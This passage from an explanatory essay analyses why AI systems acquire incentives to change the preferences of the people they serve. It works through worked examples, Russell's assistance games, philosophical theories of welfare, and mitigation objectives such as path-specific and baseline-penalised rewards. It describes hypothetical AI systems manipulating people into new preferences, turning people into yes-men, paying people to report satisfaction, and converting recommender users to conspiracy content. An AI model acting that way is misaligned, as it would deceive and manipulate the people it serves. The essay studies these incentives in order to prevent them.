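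Both prediction rules have the same influence diagram, but the recommender adapts to its influence on people under only one of them, so no criterion based only on this diagram can be right about both. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the example casts doubt on the graphical method and on several studies that apply it. They would therefore trust the method only when non-decision mechanisms have no incoming arrows, though they leave open whether it could be extended to other cases. How much real recommenders change people's opinions is an empirical question that cannot be settled with either kind of graph.

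### When B is an agent too

In the project example, A and B both make decisions, but the criterion applies only to diagrams with one decision. A modeller can still apply it by fixing B's policy in advance and treating B's vote as a chance node. The calculation above did this, with B voting to block the project exactly when B objects to it. The criterion then shows whether A could gain through B's preferences given that policy, but not whether B would keep the policy after learning about the campaign.

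Suppose B can sign an irrevocable instruction to vote against the project. If B objects and expects a campaign, B signs. The campaign may still change B's preferences but not B's vote, so A loses *c* by running it. If B doesn't expect a campaign, B has no reason to sign, and A can gain 7.2λ − *c* as before. Whether A has an instrumental control incentive on B's preferences therefore depends on what each agent expects of the other.

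Hammond and colleagues propose that a theory of incentives for several agents should be based on checking whether an agent has a given incentive in any rational outcome of the game, such as an equilibrium. They note that existing work on incentives covered only one agent with one decision, and hope mechanised games will help generalise it. Mishra and colleagues have since developed a way to evaluate and modify incentives in causal games through interventions. In the project example, a designer could intervene on the board's voting rule to see how A's incentive changes.

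An older line of work identifies reasons for action in influence diagrams with several agents, though it doesn't single out preference change. Pfeffer and Gal (2007), in *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games*, study when an agent has any reason to care which decision it makes. They prove that four patterns cover every such case, provided that the agents draw only distinctions that make a real difference. As with the path criterion, finding a pattern shows that the agent would care under some values of the model's parameters.

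*Identifying reasoning patterns in games* (2012) calls one of its patterns manipulation, using the word in a wider sense that doesn't require anyone's preferences to change. It analyses a game in which a principal makes offers to an agent, who may be a good type that likes to work hard or a bad type that prefers not to. The algorithm finds that the principal manipulates the agent at each stage, and that the agent's effort in the first round manipulates the principal's decision in the second. To find out whether A would influence B by changing what B wants, a modeller has to add θ to the diagram and look for a path through θ.

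Leaving out an agent can also hide an incentive. Kenton and colleagues discuss a learning system with two parts, a critic that predicts the reward of each possible action and an actor that uses those predictions to choose actions. The critic's utility depends on how accurately it predicts, and the actor's utility is the critic's score for the chosen action. Paul Christiano had pointed out that an apparently reasonable diagram treats only the critic as an agent. According to the criterion, the system then has no instrumental control incentive on the state of the world or on the reward, even though in practice it is trying to influence both.

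Kenton and colleagues' method identifies the actor as a second agent, so the single-agent criterion no longer applies. They argue that a criterion for several agents would need to capture the combined influence of the actor and the critic. If we draw the two as a single agent, the diagram shows the incentive on both the state and the reward. Similarly, a recommender might have one part that predicts clicks and another that shows the post with the highest prediction. If the state includes the user's opinions, a diagram that treats only the predictor as an agent could leave out an incentive for the whole system to change them.

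## Goals that refer to another agent's preferences

When B has no power, A gains nothing by changing B's preferences, but only because A has an outcome goal. Suppose A instead has a preference-satisfaction goal, meaning it succeeds when the board's decision matches what B wants. For example, A might be an assistant whose makers have told it to keep B satisfied. A can then succeed either by getting the board to do what B wants or by getting B to want what the board will do anyway.

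### The project example with the new goal

A now gets 10 if the decision matches B's preference at the time of the decision, and 0 otherwise. B's chance of objecting (0.8), the campaign's chance of winning over an objector (0.9) and B's power λ are the same as before.

B gets the preferred decision if B supports the project, or if B objects and the board follows the vote. Without the campaign, A expects 10 × (0.2 + 0.8λ) = 2 + 8λ. With the campaign, the chance that B objects is only 0.08, so A expects 10 × (0.92 + 0.08λ) = 9.2 + 0.8λ, minus the cost *c*. A's expected gain from the campaign is 7.2(1 − λ) − *c*.

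| Chance that the board honours B's choice (λ) | A's expected utility without the campaign | With the campaign, before its cost | Gain before cost | Gain before cost with the outcome goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 9.4 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 2 | 9.2 | 7.2 | 0 |

A campaign that costs 1.8 is now worthwhile only when λ is below 0.75, whereas with the outcome goal λ had to be above 0.25. A stronger veto gives A less to gain from changing B's preferences, because if B can block the project, B gets what it wants without any help. A gains most when λ is 0, and this gain doesn't require B to vote or do anything else.

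We can separate the part of the gain that depends on B's behaviour from the part that doesn't. Let V(*b*, θ) be the utility A expects if B votes *b* and has preferences θ. Changing θ to θ′ is worth

Σ [π(*b* | *s*, θ′) − π(*b* | *s*, θ)] × V(*b*, θ′) + Σ π(*b* | *s*, θ) × [V(*b*, θ′) − V(*b*, θ)]

with both sums over all *b*. The first sum is what A gains because B votes differently. The second is what A gains because the same vote, with the same results, now suits B better or worse. With an outcome goal, V doesn't depend on θ, so the second sum is zero. When the campaign turns an objector into a supporter, the first sum is 10λ and the second is 10 − 20λ. If λ is 0, they come to 0 and 10, so the whole gain comes from B's new attitude to an unchanged decision. If λ is 1, they come to 10 and −10, which cancel because B was already getting the preferred decision.

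Suppose that λ is 0, that A knows that B objects, and that A can have the project stopped at a cost of *k*. Doing nothing is worth 0 to A, stopping the project is worth 10 − *k*, and the campaign is worth 9 − *c*. Changing B is therefore A's best option when *c* is less than both *k* − 1 and 9. If stopping the project costs 4, A will run any campaign that costs less than 3. If stopping it costs 12, A won't stop it but will run any campaign that costs less than 9.

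A can do better still if it can see whether the campaign worked and stop the project if it didn't. If *k* is below 10, this plan is worth 10 − *c* − 0.1*k*, so it is better than stopping the project immediately whenever *c* is below 0.9*k*.

### Evaluation, reports and direct readings

A can gain from changing B's preferences even if B does nothing. Whether this violates the action-only assumption depends on how the model represents B's satisfaction.

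In the simplest case, the reference to B's preferences appears only in A's utility function. The assumption doesn't restrict this function, which can depend on B's preferences as well as the state, as in *u*(*s′*, θ′). In the causal diagram, a path runs from the campaign to B's preferences and then directly to A's utility, without passing through B's vote or the board's decision. A can therefore have an instrumental control incentive on B's preferences, even though they affect the world only through B's actions.

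Whether the assumption holds depends on how A learns what B wants. In the first calculation, A runs the campaign because it knows the general odds, so its action doesn't depend on what this particular B wants. In the second, A knows that B objects. If B said so, A learned it from B's action, and the assumption still holds. If A could tell without B doing anything, B's preferences would affect A's action directly, and the assumption would fail.

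In another case, B reports being satisfied or dissatisfied, perhaps by filling in a survey form, which is an action, so the action-only assumption holds. But if A's utility is the score on the form, A really has an outcome goal about forms, which it can reach without satisfying B. Suppose λ is 0 and an objecting B would tick "satisfied" in return for a payment that costs A 1. Paying is then worth 9 to A and the campaign is worth 9 − *c*, so A will pay, and B will still dislike the project as much as before.

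A device might read B's preferences directly and show a score on a screen. Two people who did the same thing but wanted different outcomes would get different scores. If the screen is part of the world state, the action-only assumption fails. The policy-only version also fails if the device responds to what B wants rather than to what B would do.

Some research points towards such devices. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) describes brain-imaging studies in which researchers predicted simple choices above chance several seconds in advance, such as whether someone would press a button with the left or right hand. In another study, researchers predicted whether people would find an upcoming picture pleasing. These results are far from reading someone's opinion of a building project, and predicting a button press is closer to reading part of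 a person's policy than to reading a preference.

Facial expressions are harder to classify because a smile, like Mr Jones's frown, may be an action or an involuntary symptom, so it could count as a report or as a direct reading. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) recalls proposing in 2001 that an AI system should learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and that designers should use this recognition to reward its behaviour. He came to see that, with either kind of smile, the system could alter people so that they expressed more happiness.

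### Engineered fanatics and yes-men

If A can choose what B will want, it will choose something easy to provide. Suppose B wants a playground on an empty site that is bad for one. A would score 3 for building B a playground, 6 for building a park for someone who wanted a park, and 8 for building a car park for someone who wanted a car park. If B's preferences are easy to change, A will make B want a car park. Stuart Armstrong calls people whom an AI has changed in this way "engineered fanatics".

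Armstrong considered a test for this kind of manipulation. Suppose the designers add 5 to A's score whenever B wants a park, whatever A builds. If A can't influence B, the bonus doesn't change what A does, because A's actions don't affect whether A gets it. If A can influence B, the park is now worth 11 and the car park 8, so A makes B want a park instead. We could therefore try several scoring rules that ought to be equivalent, and suspect manipulation if people's preferences end up different depending on the rule.

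But Armstrong saw that an AI might instead turn people into yes-men, who agree to anything it suggests. A yes-man will accept the car park under the first scoring rule and the park under the second. Agent A therefore has a reason to make the same change to B under both rules, so the test doesn't detect the manipulation.

A can turn B into a yes-man without changing what B wants. B might still want a playground but no longer have the confidence to reject A's proposals. If A's score depends on B's agreement, turning B into a yes-man is enough. If it depends on B's actual preferences, A has to make B sincerely want whatever A proposes.

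An AI that serves many people could also change whose preferences count. In one version of Hibbard's design, people rate possible futures from 0 to 1 and the system maximises the average. Suppose three people give ratings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, for an average of 0.6. If the system leaves the dead out of its calculations, the third person's death raises the average to 0.85. Creating a fourth person who rates everything at 1 raises it from 0.6 to 0.7. To prevent both, Hibbard sets a person's rating to 0 for any future in which they have died, and has the system judge its plans by the ratings of the people who exist when it makes them.

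### Russell's proposal

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed something close to a preference-satisfaction goal as the basis for safe AI. In what he calls the standard model, designers give a machine a fixed objective, which is dangerous if the objective is even slightly wrong. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* proposes three principles instead. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) counts requests, inaction and even the objects and institutions people have made as behaviour.

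Russell makes this precise with assistance games, like the earlier one in which a human and a robot share a utility function that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible utility function and revises these probabilities as it watches the human. The human knows this and may act in ways that teach the robot.

A robot in this position therefore never has a reason to prevent the human from switching it off. Suppose the robot has a plan that is worth 10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Going ahead is worth 2 on average. If the robot waits and lets the human decide, the human will switch it off only when the plan is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

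The human's decision is useful to the robot because it reveals a preference that the robot didn't create. Suppose the robot can first run a campaign that has a 90% chance of turning someone who would hate the plan into someone who values it at 10, and that the robot evaluates the outcome by the preferences the human has afterwards. The human then accepts the plan with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96. If the campaign itself lowers the payoff by *c*, the expected payoff is 9.6 − *c*, compared with 6 without the campaign. The robot will therefore run the campaign if *c* is less than 3.6, and it will do so without interfering with its off switch. The simplest assistance game excludes this possibility through the fixed-preference assumption, under which the human's payoff function never changes.

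Russell recognises that real preferences change with experience, and he considers this very important. He finds it hard to explain how such a change could be rational, since it makes a person's future self less likely to do what the person wants now. Yet infants don't have adult preferences, so people must acquire them somehow. Russell thinks they do so partly by adopting preferences that explain the behaviour of the people around them. He asks which version of a person a machine should help, and warns that the machine might gradually mould people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, as culture and propaganda already do. He lists removing the machine's incentive to do this as an open problem.

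According to *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a reader's summary of Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell thinks a machine can avoid the problem by optimising human preferences themselves rather than a proxy for them. The reader doubts that this is possible, since every decision relies on some proxy. Even if it is possible, it only stops A from forging survey forms or paying B to tick "satisfied". After a successful campaign, B really does want the project, so a machine that measures B's preferences perfectly will still count the campaign as a success.

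Kanwal and Tran argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people construct their preferences partly through using technology, rather than having fixed preferences for a machine to discover. They conclude that designers should try to govern how those preferences develop, which requires deciding which influences are acceptable. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call for a new field of research on such questions and distinguish permissible preference change from manipulation.

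### Whether helpful systems reduce human agency

Mitelut and colleagues make a stronger claim than Russell. They argue that AI systems that faithfully do what people intend will take away people's agency, even if the systems are truthful and don't seek power, and that this is a necessary result of optimisation. They define agency as having many future options that lead to well-being and being able to pursue them.

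Mitelut and colleagues start from the premise that people's intentions respond to their surroundings, and that people can't reliably tell when someone else has shaped those intentions. They support this with psychological research on the sense of agency, the feeling of being in control of one's actions. The brain seems to produce this feeling by comparing what happened with what it expected, and experimenters can induce it falsely, for instance by priming people with cues they don't consciously notice. This research gives some reason to think people could overlook a change in their own goals, but it doesn't show that an AI system would try to cause one.

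The other main premise is that simplifying people's goals is easier than solving their increasingly complex problems, so a system that seeks approval will eventually simplify the goals. In the project example, this means that *c* is below *k* − 1. That may often be true, but Mitelut and colleagues don't measure how hard either task is, and a system that could easily give people what they wanted would have no reason to change their goals. The premise also requires the system to gain from the intentions people will have later. In Mitelut and colleagues' formula, an intent-aligned system chooses the action that it expects a human to rate most highly, given the human's intent. The formula doesn't specify whether that is the human's intent now or after the system has acted.

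In the first of their simulations, a person chooses at random among four actions that give rewards of 1, 4, 10 and 100 with probabilities of 100%, 25%, 10% and 1%, so each has an average reward of 1. An AI system watches and estimates the value of each action, giving more weight to recent rewards. Over ten runs of 10,000 choices each, it ranked the four actions best an average of 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time, although the person had no reason to favour any of them. The system had no influence on the person, so this shows only that its advice could be biased.

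In the next simulation, random outside influences gradually change how much the person values each action. The person keeps choosing all four about equally often. Mitelut and colleagues then add a system that recommends whichever action it estimates the person values most and slightly increases how much the person values it. Each increase is only 1/200 the size of the random influences, but the person comes to choose a single action almost exclusively.

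Such small nudges could have a large effect because they accumulate, while random influences mostly cancel out. If 10,000 random influences of size 1 are each equally likely to push a value up or down, they typically add up to only about 100. Ten thousand nudges of 0.005 in the same direction add up to 50. An action that is slightly ahead also gets more recommendations, which put it further ahead.

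However, Mitelut and colleagues programmed the nudges into the simulation, so every recommendation nudges the person, whether or not this increases the system's score. The result therefore shows that a system can narrow someone's preferences without any incentive to do so, but it doesn't support the claim that optimisation leads systems to change people's intentions. Even a system that knew only the person's original values, and never updated them, narrowed the person's choices somewhat. Mitelut and colleagues prevented the narrowing by limiting how far the system could change the value of any option.

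It is also unclear whether the simulated person is worse off. All four actions remain available, and the person gets considerably more reward than without the system because the favoured action has become so valuable to them. Mitelut and colleagues recognise that adding up the value of a person's goals could hide the loss of some of them, so they propose an extra penalty whenever a goal loses value. Someone who cared only about satisfying preferences would ask why the penalty is needed if the person gets so much more of what they now want.

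### Whether satisfying an induced preference benefits anyone

Carroll, Foote and colleagues observe that the right objective for an assistant depends on what counts as welfare for people whose preferences change, and on which of those changes are legitimate. Philosophers still disagree about both. The desire-fulfilment theory, on which someone's life goes better the more it fulfils their desires, is a natural starting point.

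In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) tests this theory by imagining that someone injects you with an addictive drug and promises you a lifetime's supply. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful, but going without one for more than an hour would be very painful. You would rather not become an addict, and you will always regret having become one, but your regret is weaker than your morning desire.

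Suppose each day's fulfilled desire counts as 5 and each day's regret as −1. Over 10,000 days, the addiction adds 40,000 to your total. A theory that adds up all desires, which Parfit calls summative, therefore implies that the injection benefited you. Parfit finds this implausible. Ignoring desires that people would prefer not to have doesn't fix the theory. Someone in severe pain would prefer not to have the desire for it to stop, so the revised theory would imply that the pain isn't bad for them.

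Parfit thinks it more plausible to count only global preferences, which are about a whole life or a part of life considered as a whole. Both before and after the injection, you would prefer a life without the addiction, so on this view the addiction makes your life worse. A global theory ignores each morning's desire for the drug because you have already taken those desires into account. Russell's proposal is similar in this respect. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he suggests that machines learn to predict which life each person would prefer.

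The global theory works in Parfit's case because the addict has regrets. If a campaign also changed B's view of what makes a good life, B might look back on it with gratitude. Heathwood's *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"* describes such a case. A billionaire offers to move you permanently to a city that doesn't appeal to you, with a career and friends you don't want. You will also get a pill that gradually makes you want all of this and stop missing your old life. Your old life was fine, but it left some of your desires unfulfilled.

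If we judge each life by the desires you would have in it, the new one may well be better for you. Heathwood has defended this approach, but presents the case as a reason someone might prefer to judge both lives by the desires you actually have now, by which the new life is much worse.

But if we judge by actual desires, which option is better can depend on which one you choose. Parfit imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*, when you would be glad of your choice either way. If only actual preferences count, staying at home is better if you stay at home, and the party is better if you go. The same happens with the pill. Your actual desires favour your old life before you take it and the new one once it has worked, so by this standard the change is bad only if it doesn't happen.

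Preferences can also change to fit people's circumstances without anyone trying to change them. The philosopher Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and concludes that they are sour. Elster called such preferences adaptive, and asked why a just society should aim to satisfy people's wants if a lack of options has shaped those wants. If B is certain to lose the vote, B may come to accept the project, and an A with the preference-satisfaction goal then gets 10 without campaigning. A also has a reason to make B's situation look hopeless, since this may take less effort than persuading B that the project is good.

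Defenders of preference satisfaction can reply that the fox may only be pretending not to want the grapes. If it would eat them as soon as someone brought a ladder, it still wants them, and a good measure of its preferences would count it as unsatisfied. If it has really come to prefer blackberries and ignores the ladder, it is harder to say what the fox has lost.

A broader reply is that other people and circumstances shape everyone's preferences. As Russell's point about infants suggests, if we ignored every preference shaped this way, adults would have few left to satisfy. Defenders can therefore accept that a taste for mathematics benefits the pupil who acquires it, even if the tutor who encouraged it wanted a bonus. They can also count people's preferences about how their own preferences change, which Franklin and colleagues emphasise. Someone who wants to love mathematics and wants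 not to love gambling would then gain from acquiring the first preference and lose from acquiring the second. However, a campaign could change these preferences too.

Another option is to treat frustrated desires as bad but give no credit for fulfilled ones. The addict's morning desires then add no value, and the regrets make the addiction a loss. But this doesn't remove the incentive in the project example. If A gets −10 when the decision goes against B's preference and 0 otherwise, it expects −8(1 − λ) without the campaign and −0.8(1 − λ) with it. The gain before cost is still 7.2(1 − λ), because turning an objector into a supporter removes a frustrated desire.

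Defenders can also accept that satisfying an induced preference benefits a person but argue that creating the preference may still be wrong. Someone who steals a traveller's ticket for a plane that later crashes has still committed theft, even though it saved the traveller's life. In Parfit's example, it is wrong to make someone an addict without their consent, but once they are addicted, it is better to give them the drug than to leave them in pain. This reply separates what is good for B from what A may do to B. But if A's only goal is to satisfy B's preferences, A has no reason to respect that distinction unless B still objects to the change after it has happened.

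## Objectives meant to remove the gain from changing preferences

If A won't respect B's preferences of its own accord, a designer can look for an objective under which A gains nothing by changing them. Most proposals do this by scoring A's actions with some version of B's preferences that A can't alter, such as the ones B had at the start or would have had without A.

### Learning a goal without steering it

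An agent that learns its goal from people while pursuing it may try to influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent for career advice and adopts whatever goal the parent names. The child will get a reward of 10 if the goal is to be a banker, but only 1 if it is to be a doctor, which is harder.

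Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine how likely each reward function is to be the right one, so the agent can only discover those facts. With R for a reward function, μ for a possible environment and *h* for everything the agent has done and observed, this means

P(R | *h*) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | *h*), summed over all μ

The agent's actions can affect *h*, and so what it learns about μ, but not P(R | μ). If the parents always agree, the child's learning is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals what both think.

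A process is riggable if the agent's policy can change the reward function it ends up with, averaged over everything that might happen. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child can then choose a goal by choosing whom to ask, and asks the mother. The child would ask her even if doing so reduced the reward by 1 under either goal, because that would still yield 9 under the banker's goal, while asking the father would yield 1 under the doctor's. But asking the mother would then be worse under both goals, since it would be worth 9 instead of 10 under the banker's goal and 0 instead of 1 under the doctor's.

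A process can be unriggable and still influenceable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and its goal is to win. Before the toss, the program can arrange to be rewarded when its opponent wins instead of when it wins. The chance that its goal will be a win for white is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. But the program will make this change, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

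Armstrong and colleagues show that designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by defining the goal as whatever the agent would have learned under a fixed default policy. For example, an agent told to maximise the reward function that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write one itself. Tampering with the envelope is useless if the agent must instead maximise the function that person would have written had the agent never been switched on.

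They tested this in a small grid with money on one side and a stethoscope on the other, where each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The default policy is to walk to the mother, so her answer defines the right goal. When both parents would say "doctor", an ordinary agent avoids asking. Its goal then remains an even mixture of valuing the money and valuing the stethoscope, so it takes the money for an expected reward of 4.9, but it scores −0.1 under the right goal. The agent with the counterfactual goal picks up the stethoscope and scores 0.9.

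The method would also stop A from campaigning to change B's mind, provided that A's goal is to satisfy the preferences B would have had without A. But the method makes the goal hard to correct. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. The designers therefore have to settle much in advance, including what counts as asking a parent.

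### Leaving out the route through preferences

A campaign can benefit A even if A has nothing to learn about its own goal, as when A wants the board to approve its project. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) offers a method that covers both cases. The paper calls part of the state delicate if it is hard to write a good reward for it and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The agent then maximises only the effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate part.

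Let Z be the delicate part, *a* an action the agent is considering, *ā* a default action and π the policy the agent expects to follow later. Apart from a constant that is the same for every action, the path-specific objective is

U(π, *a*, Z_*ā*)

This is the utility the agent would get from *a* if Z developed as it would have under *ā*. To use it, the designers or the agent

1. choose the default action *ā* and the later policy π,
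2. predict how Z would develop after *ā*,
3. calculate the utility of each possible action with Z set to that prediction and everything else responding normally, and
4. select the action with the highest utility.

In the project example, let Z be B's preferences and let the default be not to campaign. When the board always follows B's vote and the campaign costs 1.8, an A that wants approval expects 2 without the campaign and 7.4 with it. Under the path-specific objective, A evaluates the campaign as if it left B's preferences unchanged, so campaigning has a value of 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 and A doesn't do it. When the board ignores B's vote, the values under this objective are also 2 and 0.2 for an A that wants to satisfy B. In the modified diagram, no path runs from A's decision to B's preferences, so A has no instrumental control incentive on them.

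Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path always gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but someone is standing on it, and the agent can get through only by pushing them into the river. An ordinary agent does so. If the person's position is treated as delicate and the default leaves them on the path, the short path is worth nothing to the agent, so it takes the long one.

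The agent can still benefit from an accident. Farquhar and colleagues made it choose a random action 10% of the time, so it sometimes accidentally knocked the person into the river and then took the short path. They think this flexibility is often desirable. Similarly, a recommender that has accidentally changed someone's tastes will then serve the new tastes and benefit from them.

The choice of default depends on what the designers can predict. They can simulate a trusted policy and see how the person's preferences develop under it. Armstrong and colleagues' counterfactual goals are a version of this approach. Designers can also use a rule for how preferences normally change, or assume preferences stay as they are now, as Everitt and colleagues' redesigned recommender does when it predicts clicks from the user's original opinions.

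### Changing preferences without a motive

Farquhar and colleagues also tested their objective on simulated recommenders, using a set-up from Krueger, Maharaj and Leike. The simulation had ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who clicked came back more often, and all users grew more interested in whatever the system showed them. Every ten steps, copies of the recommenders with the most clicks replaced the ones with the fewest. This favoured recommenders that attracted predictable users and made their tastes even more predictable.

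Farquhar and colleagues removed the effect of changes in users' tastes from the score that decided which recommenders survived. With each of the three kinds of default, tastes drifted less than before and the recommenders were about as accurate. The extra calculation added less than 15% to training time. Users' loyalty changed as much as before. The researchers intended this because they saw nothing wrong with winning loyalty through good service.

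But users' tastes still drifted. Even a recommender that chose at random changed them somewhat, because users came to like whatever they saw. An accurate recommender changed them faster, because it kept showing people the same topics. It chose topics that users already liked in order to get clicks, and the change in their tastes was a side effect.

Suppose a user clicks on calm political posts 50% of the time and on angry ones 60% of the time, and reading angry posts makes people angrier. A path-specific recommender calculates the clicks as if the user's outlook stayed the same. It still shows the angry posts, because the user already clicks on them more often. The user becomes angrier even though the recommender gains nothing from the change.

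The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part of the state is also stable, which Farquhar and colleagues define as being unlikely to be harmed by actions not aimed at changing it. They compare a state that is stable but open to manipulation to a puzzle box, which opens when someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, because these already withstand pressure from many directions. Stability is hard to prove, though a single counterexample can disprove it. The earlier case of the mace in the mobile game is related, because an agent can systematically influence a variable through something correlated with it.

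The objective is also hard to calculate. Over more than one step, experiments alone can't identify the effects it depends on, because nobody can observe the agent taking one action while the person's preferences develop as if it had taken another. A simulator can compute these effects only if it models people accurately. The designers also need a causal diagram, a way to observe preferences, and a decision about what to treat as delicate. The objective doesn't reward the agent for changing preferences in ways that people would welcome, so it is less suitable for a tutor than for a shopping assistant.

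### Penalising departures from a baseline

Another approach is to penalise changes in preferences whether or not the system has an incentive to cause them. An early example, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), proposed predicting, before a recommender is deployed, how it would change its users' preferences, and penalising changes that departed from a trusted baseline.

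The baseline is difficult to choose. If it is the user's initial preferences, the system has an incentive to stop those preferences from changing at all. People's tastes change anyway, so a better baseline might be the preferences they would develop without the system. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues would ideally use the preferences people would develop if they had access to all content and could process it. Since nobody can observe those, they used the preferences users would develop with a recommender that chose at random. Random choice removes the recommender's control, but a random feed still influences users, as Farquhar and colleagues' simulation showed.

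In the end they used both baselines. Let *r*(*u*) be the value of the item a user picks, according to preferences *u*. At each step, the penalised recommender maximises the expected value of

*r*(current preferences) + *r*(initial preferences) + *r*(preferences under random recommendations)

with equal weights. A user whom the recommender has drawn far away from both baselines will pick items that score badly on the last two terms.

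The experiment used simulated users whose preferences were points on a circle. Their preferences began near 130°, but users made more predictable choices when their preferences were near 80° or 270°, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting preferences toward those points. The table shows average totals for recommenders that planned ahead.

| Preferences used to value the chosen items | Engagement only | With penalties |
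|---|---|---|
| Those users had at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those users had at the start | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those users would have had with random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Without penalties, the recommender moved users' preferences towards a single point. Adding penalties reduced engagement by about 30% and kept preferences closer to both baselines. The higher sum is not independent evidence of success, because the penalised recommender was optimised for it.

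These recommenders learned by interacting with the simulated users directly, which would be risky with real people. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues therefore also trained some on a model of the users fitted to records of past choices. When tested on the simulated users themselves, the penalised recommender scored 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36. The fitted model ranked them correctly but underestimated the damage done by the unpenalised one, scoring it at 7.17, more than twice its true score.

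The simulation was designed so that a recommender would act on its incentive to change people, which may not happen in every real system. The method also requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, and it penalises harmless changes that differ from the baselines. Unlike a path-specific objective, it can discourage side effects, but it does so by making the system's objective depend on people's preferences. If a user began to lose interest in a topic for reasons of their own, the term for initial preferences would favour reviving that interest.

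### Dynamic Reward MDPs

Every baseline amounts to a decision about which of a person's past, present, future or hypothetical preferences should count. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare such decisions in a common framework, which they call a Dynamic Reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It consists of a tuple

(S, Θ, A, T, R_θ)

S is the set of world states, Θ the set of preferences the person might have, and A the set of actions available to the AI system. R_θ(*s*, *a*, *s′*) is the reward function of someone with preferences θ. T gives the probability of the next state and the next preferences together:

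T(*s′*, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*)

Unlike in an ordinary Markov decision process, the next state can depend on θ, so the definition doesn't impose the action-only assumption. It is still compatible with the assumption, because the tuple has no separate action for the person and T already includes the effects of anything the person does. The next state might depend on θ only because people with different preferences act differently, but the same T could also describe a person whose preferences affect the world in some other way. To tell these cases apart, a modeller has to put the person's action *b* back into the model.

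In one of the paper's examples, a person's preferences affect the world through his actions. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. He rates this situation at −1. The AI system can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three units and drinks two. The result scores a perfect 0 by his original preferences. Under his new preferences, he is anxious and still falling short, and he rates it at −5.

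An AI system that evaluates everything by Charlie's initial preferences will therefore change his preferences. The scoring standard stays fixed, so the system effectively has an outcome goal about how much Charlie drinks, and his current preferences are a means to it. A path-specific objective with Charlie's target as the delicate variable would avoid this, because it would use his original target both to predict what he drinks and to score it. Making him anxious would then appear to achieve nothing.

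### Eight objectives

In the example of Bob and the conspiracy content, the value of a step depends heavily on which of his preferences are used to judge it. Before the content converts him, Bob rates a step of it at −100 and a step on which the system does nothing at 10. Afterwards, he rates the content step at 100 and the step of doing nothing, which undoes the conversion, at −100.

Suppose the system adds up the ratings Bob gives each step as it happens. Over two steps, showing him the content twice is worth −100 + 100 = 0, and doing nothing is worth 20. Over three steps, showing it every time is worth 100, and doing nothing is worth 30. The system therefore converts Bob if it plans at least three steps ahead. If it instead uses the ratings he will give at the end, it converts him even if it plans only one step ahead, because the converted Bob will rate that step at 100.

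The table lists the eight objectives that Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare, with Bob unconverted at the start and three steps to plan for.

| Objective | Preferences that count | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each step | The system converts him | An early loss can pay for many later gains |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | The system converts him | Earlier objections count for nothing |
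| Initial reward | Those the person has at the start | The system leaves him alone | It can lock preferences in, or change them as with Charlie |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at each step without the system | The system leaves him alone | It can still push someone into a life they will hate |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those the person has at each step, but the system may not alter how they develop | The system leaves him alone | It rules out helpful influence |
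| Myopic reward | Those the person has now, for the current step only | The system leaves him alone | It ignores all later harm |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers pick | It depends on the set | The designers have to know which set is right |
| ParetoUD | All the sets the person could come to have | The system leaves him alone | Often only inaction is acceptable |

An objective can be unsafe even if it leaves Bob's preferences unchanged. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist at the start, a system optimizing initial reward keeps showing him conspiracy content, and would convert him back if he recovered. Carroll, Foote and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining the system on his latest preferences may not help, since he will say he wants more of the same.

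Natural shifts reward fails in an example adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it. If he became one, he would hate it and rate each step of his new life at −10. Without the AI system, he would keep his ambition, so the system judges a poet's life by that ambition, doesn't count his later misery, and urges him to become a poet.

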